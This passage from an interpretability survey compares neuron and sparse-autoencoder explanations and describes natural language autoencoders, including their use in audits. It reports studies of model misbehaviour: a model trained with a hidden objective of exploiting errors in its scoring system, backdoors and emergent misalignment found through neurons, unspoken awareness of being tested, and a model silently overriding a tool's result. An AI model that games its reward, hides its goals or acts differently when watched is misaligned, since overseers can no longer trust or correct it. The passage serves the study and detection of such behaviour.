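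The other check concerns how selective expert neurons are. They respond strongly to few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity thus came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may differ there.

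The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should be tested on inputs where it could fail, such as gibberish, unusual tokens, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety work often concerns these inputs, and descriptions that work on ordinary text may not carry over to them. A simple standard would be whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

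### Neurons against sparse autoencoders

The figures of 90%, 95% and 1% all describe neurons alone, so they can't show that neurons are better than latents, only that neurons are more useful than researchers thought in 2023. The agents that now write good descriptions of neurons might also write better descriptions of latents. The blind ratings from 2023 compared the two on a one-layer model and strongly favoured latents.

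Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared MLP neurons with SAEs directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that the neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs". They then built a method that uses gradients to trace which neurons produce a given output. The result weakens one reason for training a dictionary, which is that explanations in terms of neurons were expected to be much longer. Neurons are also already part of the model, and explanations that use them have no reconstruction error. But the comparison doesn't show whether people can describe neurons or SAE features better, because explanations of equal length may not be equally easy to understand.

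Vision research also offers some evidence on the other side. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components. If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, AlexNet's older architecture may partly explain this result. The study did not test sparse autoencoders, so it does not settle how neurons compare with them.

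*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap's second paper, tests whether neurons are useful, a standard that sparse autoencoders often failed to meet. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activate them and what they write, without needing labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. The paper reports trained methods as a group, so these results don't establish how neurons compare with sparse autoencoder latents.

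Neurons have a practical advantage for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because each neuron in the new model has a counterpart in the old one. Shone and Dunlap used this to look for the neurons behind backdoors and emergent misalignment, and found that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also tested methods for making a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

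None of this replaces a dictionary for the residual stream, which has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that a well-trained transformer working near its capacity compresses features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. The residual stream needs compression more because every layer shares it, and overlap everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting up a network's weights that found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If this view is right, Goodfire's results and the older case for superposition could both be correct about different parts of the network. It would most weaken the case for dictionaries trained on MLP neurons, like those of Bricken and colleagues, and would affect the case for residual-stream collections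 such as Gemma Scope much less.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder keeps the basic idea of a sparse autoencoder, which is to squeeze an activation through something readable and then rebuild it. The readable part is a piece of text instead of a short list of active latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training repeats these steps:

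1. Run the original model on ordinary text, take an activation h from one layer, and scale it to length 1.
2. Give the verbalizer a fixed prompt with h in place of one token's embedding. It writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which consists of the first layers of the model and a learned linear map with an offset. It never sees h, and it outputs a guess ĥ.
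4. Reward the verbalizer according to −‖h − ĥ‖², so that it becomes more likely to write explanations that lead to good reconstructions.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

Step 4 uses reinforcement learning because a gradient can't pass through the choice of words. Step 5 is ordinary regression. As with a sparse autoencoder, nobody labels what an activation means.

The error term doesn't require the description z to make sense. Without preparation, copies of a model write nonsense when they receive an activation as a token, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both copies on summaries. To make these, they cut passages off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns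 to write this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier style.

After this preparation, reconstructions explained about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60 to 80%. Explanations also became more informative on five tests where researchers knew what the activation should contain, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86%.

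The summaries are a reason for caution because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write, their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" by asking Opus to imagine a model's internal processing, which introduces unknown biases. When an explanation sounds like an account of a model's thoughts, this is therefore partly because the training text sounds that way.

To check that the text corresponds to something the model uses, they edited it. Opus 4.6 was completing the "grab it" couplet from the earlier study of Claude Haiku 3.5, and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along

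Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original.

Errors common to both reconstructions cancel in this difference. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, so the explanation described a real plan, but incompletely.

### What written descriptions found in audits

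The descriptions were most useful when nobody knew what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Explanations of its activations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" in the prompt, which might have seemed the obvious trigger. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian answer. So the researchers suspected faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples.

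In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The written explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. To help test this hypothesis, the researchers traced the effects of sparse autoencoder latents, including one for numbers ending in 91.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the two methods in the auditing game with the hidden objective. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on the same layer of the model, using only general data. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the written descriptions, and under 3% of the time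 without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

The verbalizer clearly did better, but the conditions favoured it. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from invented documents about the scoring errors. Some explanations even named the fictional Oxford study in those documents. The test is still fair, because an auditor working for a developer could use the same advantage, but it is harder to tell how much of an explanation came from the activation and how much came from the verbalizer's weights. The layer also mattered, since a version trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but never their common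 cause. The agent also did well without any descriptions when it could search only the original training documents.

Anthropic also used the method to look for suspicions of being tested that don't appear in a model's output. Explanations referred to being in a test in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. In ordinary use, the figure was under 1%, according to Anthropic. The researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be counted by mistake. A mention of a test may also reflect recognition of a benchmark's format rather than suspicion that somebody is checking the model's honesty.

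Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. Making the prompts more realistic lowered measured awareness of being tested or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, and steering the model towards thinking it was in a test raised it. But on a test involving blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own words did, so the percentages don't reliably measure how often a model believes it is being tested.

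### Plausible but false descriptions

The explanations contain many false statements. One explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another, of a text about Korean historical records, named a specific source that the text doesn't mention. Such details are usually related to the subject, and readers can catch them by checking the original text. A false claim about what the model is planning is much harder to catch, because there is no text to compare it with.

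The rate of false claims stayed about level during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Training rewards text that leads the reconstructor to the right activation, and an invented detail on the right subject may do that well enough. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on a related subject hurt more than deleting one on an unrelated subject. These differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. General themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more often right than those that appeared once.

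The researchers also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their parts made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the explanations' ordinary meaning. The verbalizer may still infer things the activation doesn't contain. A sparse autoencoder can also mislead, usually through a bad description of a latent, but its encoder is too simple to add inferences of this kind, and a researcher can check the description against the texts on which the latent fires.

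The method requires a lot of compute, which limits how often anyone can use it. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Describing each activation then requires generating about 500 tokens, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would require about five million. A sparse autoencoder encodes a token with one matrix multiplication, which makes it far more practical for monitoring a whole training run.

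*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, November 2026) trains a language model to write examples that strongly activate a given direction. The reward is the cosine similarity between that direction and the activations that the examples produce in the original model. Anyone can check an example by running it through the original model, but can't check a description of the model's internal state this way. On Qwen3.6-27B, the examples matched new activations better than a natural language autoencoder or a search through existing text did, and they activated 89% of sparse autoencoder latents that the method had not trained on. Researchers still have to interpret the examples, since a text about a bridge in San Francisco could activate a latent for bridges, for the city or for tourism.
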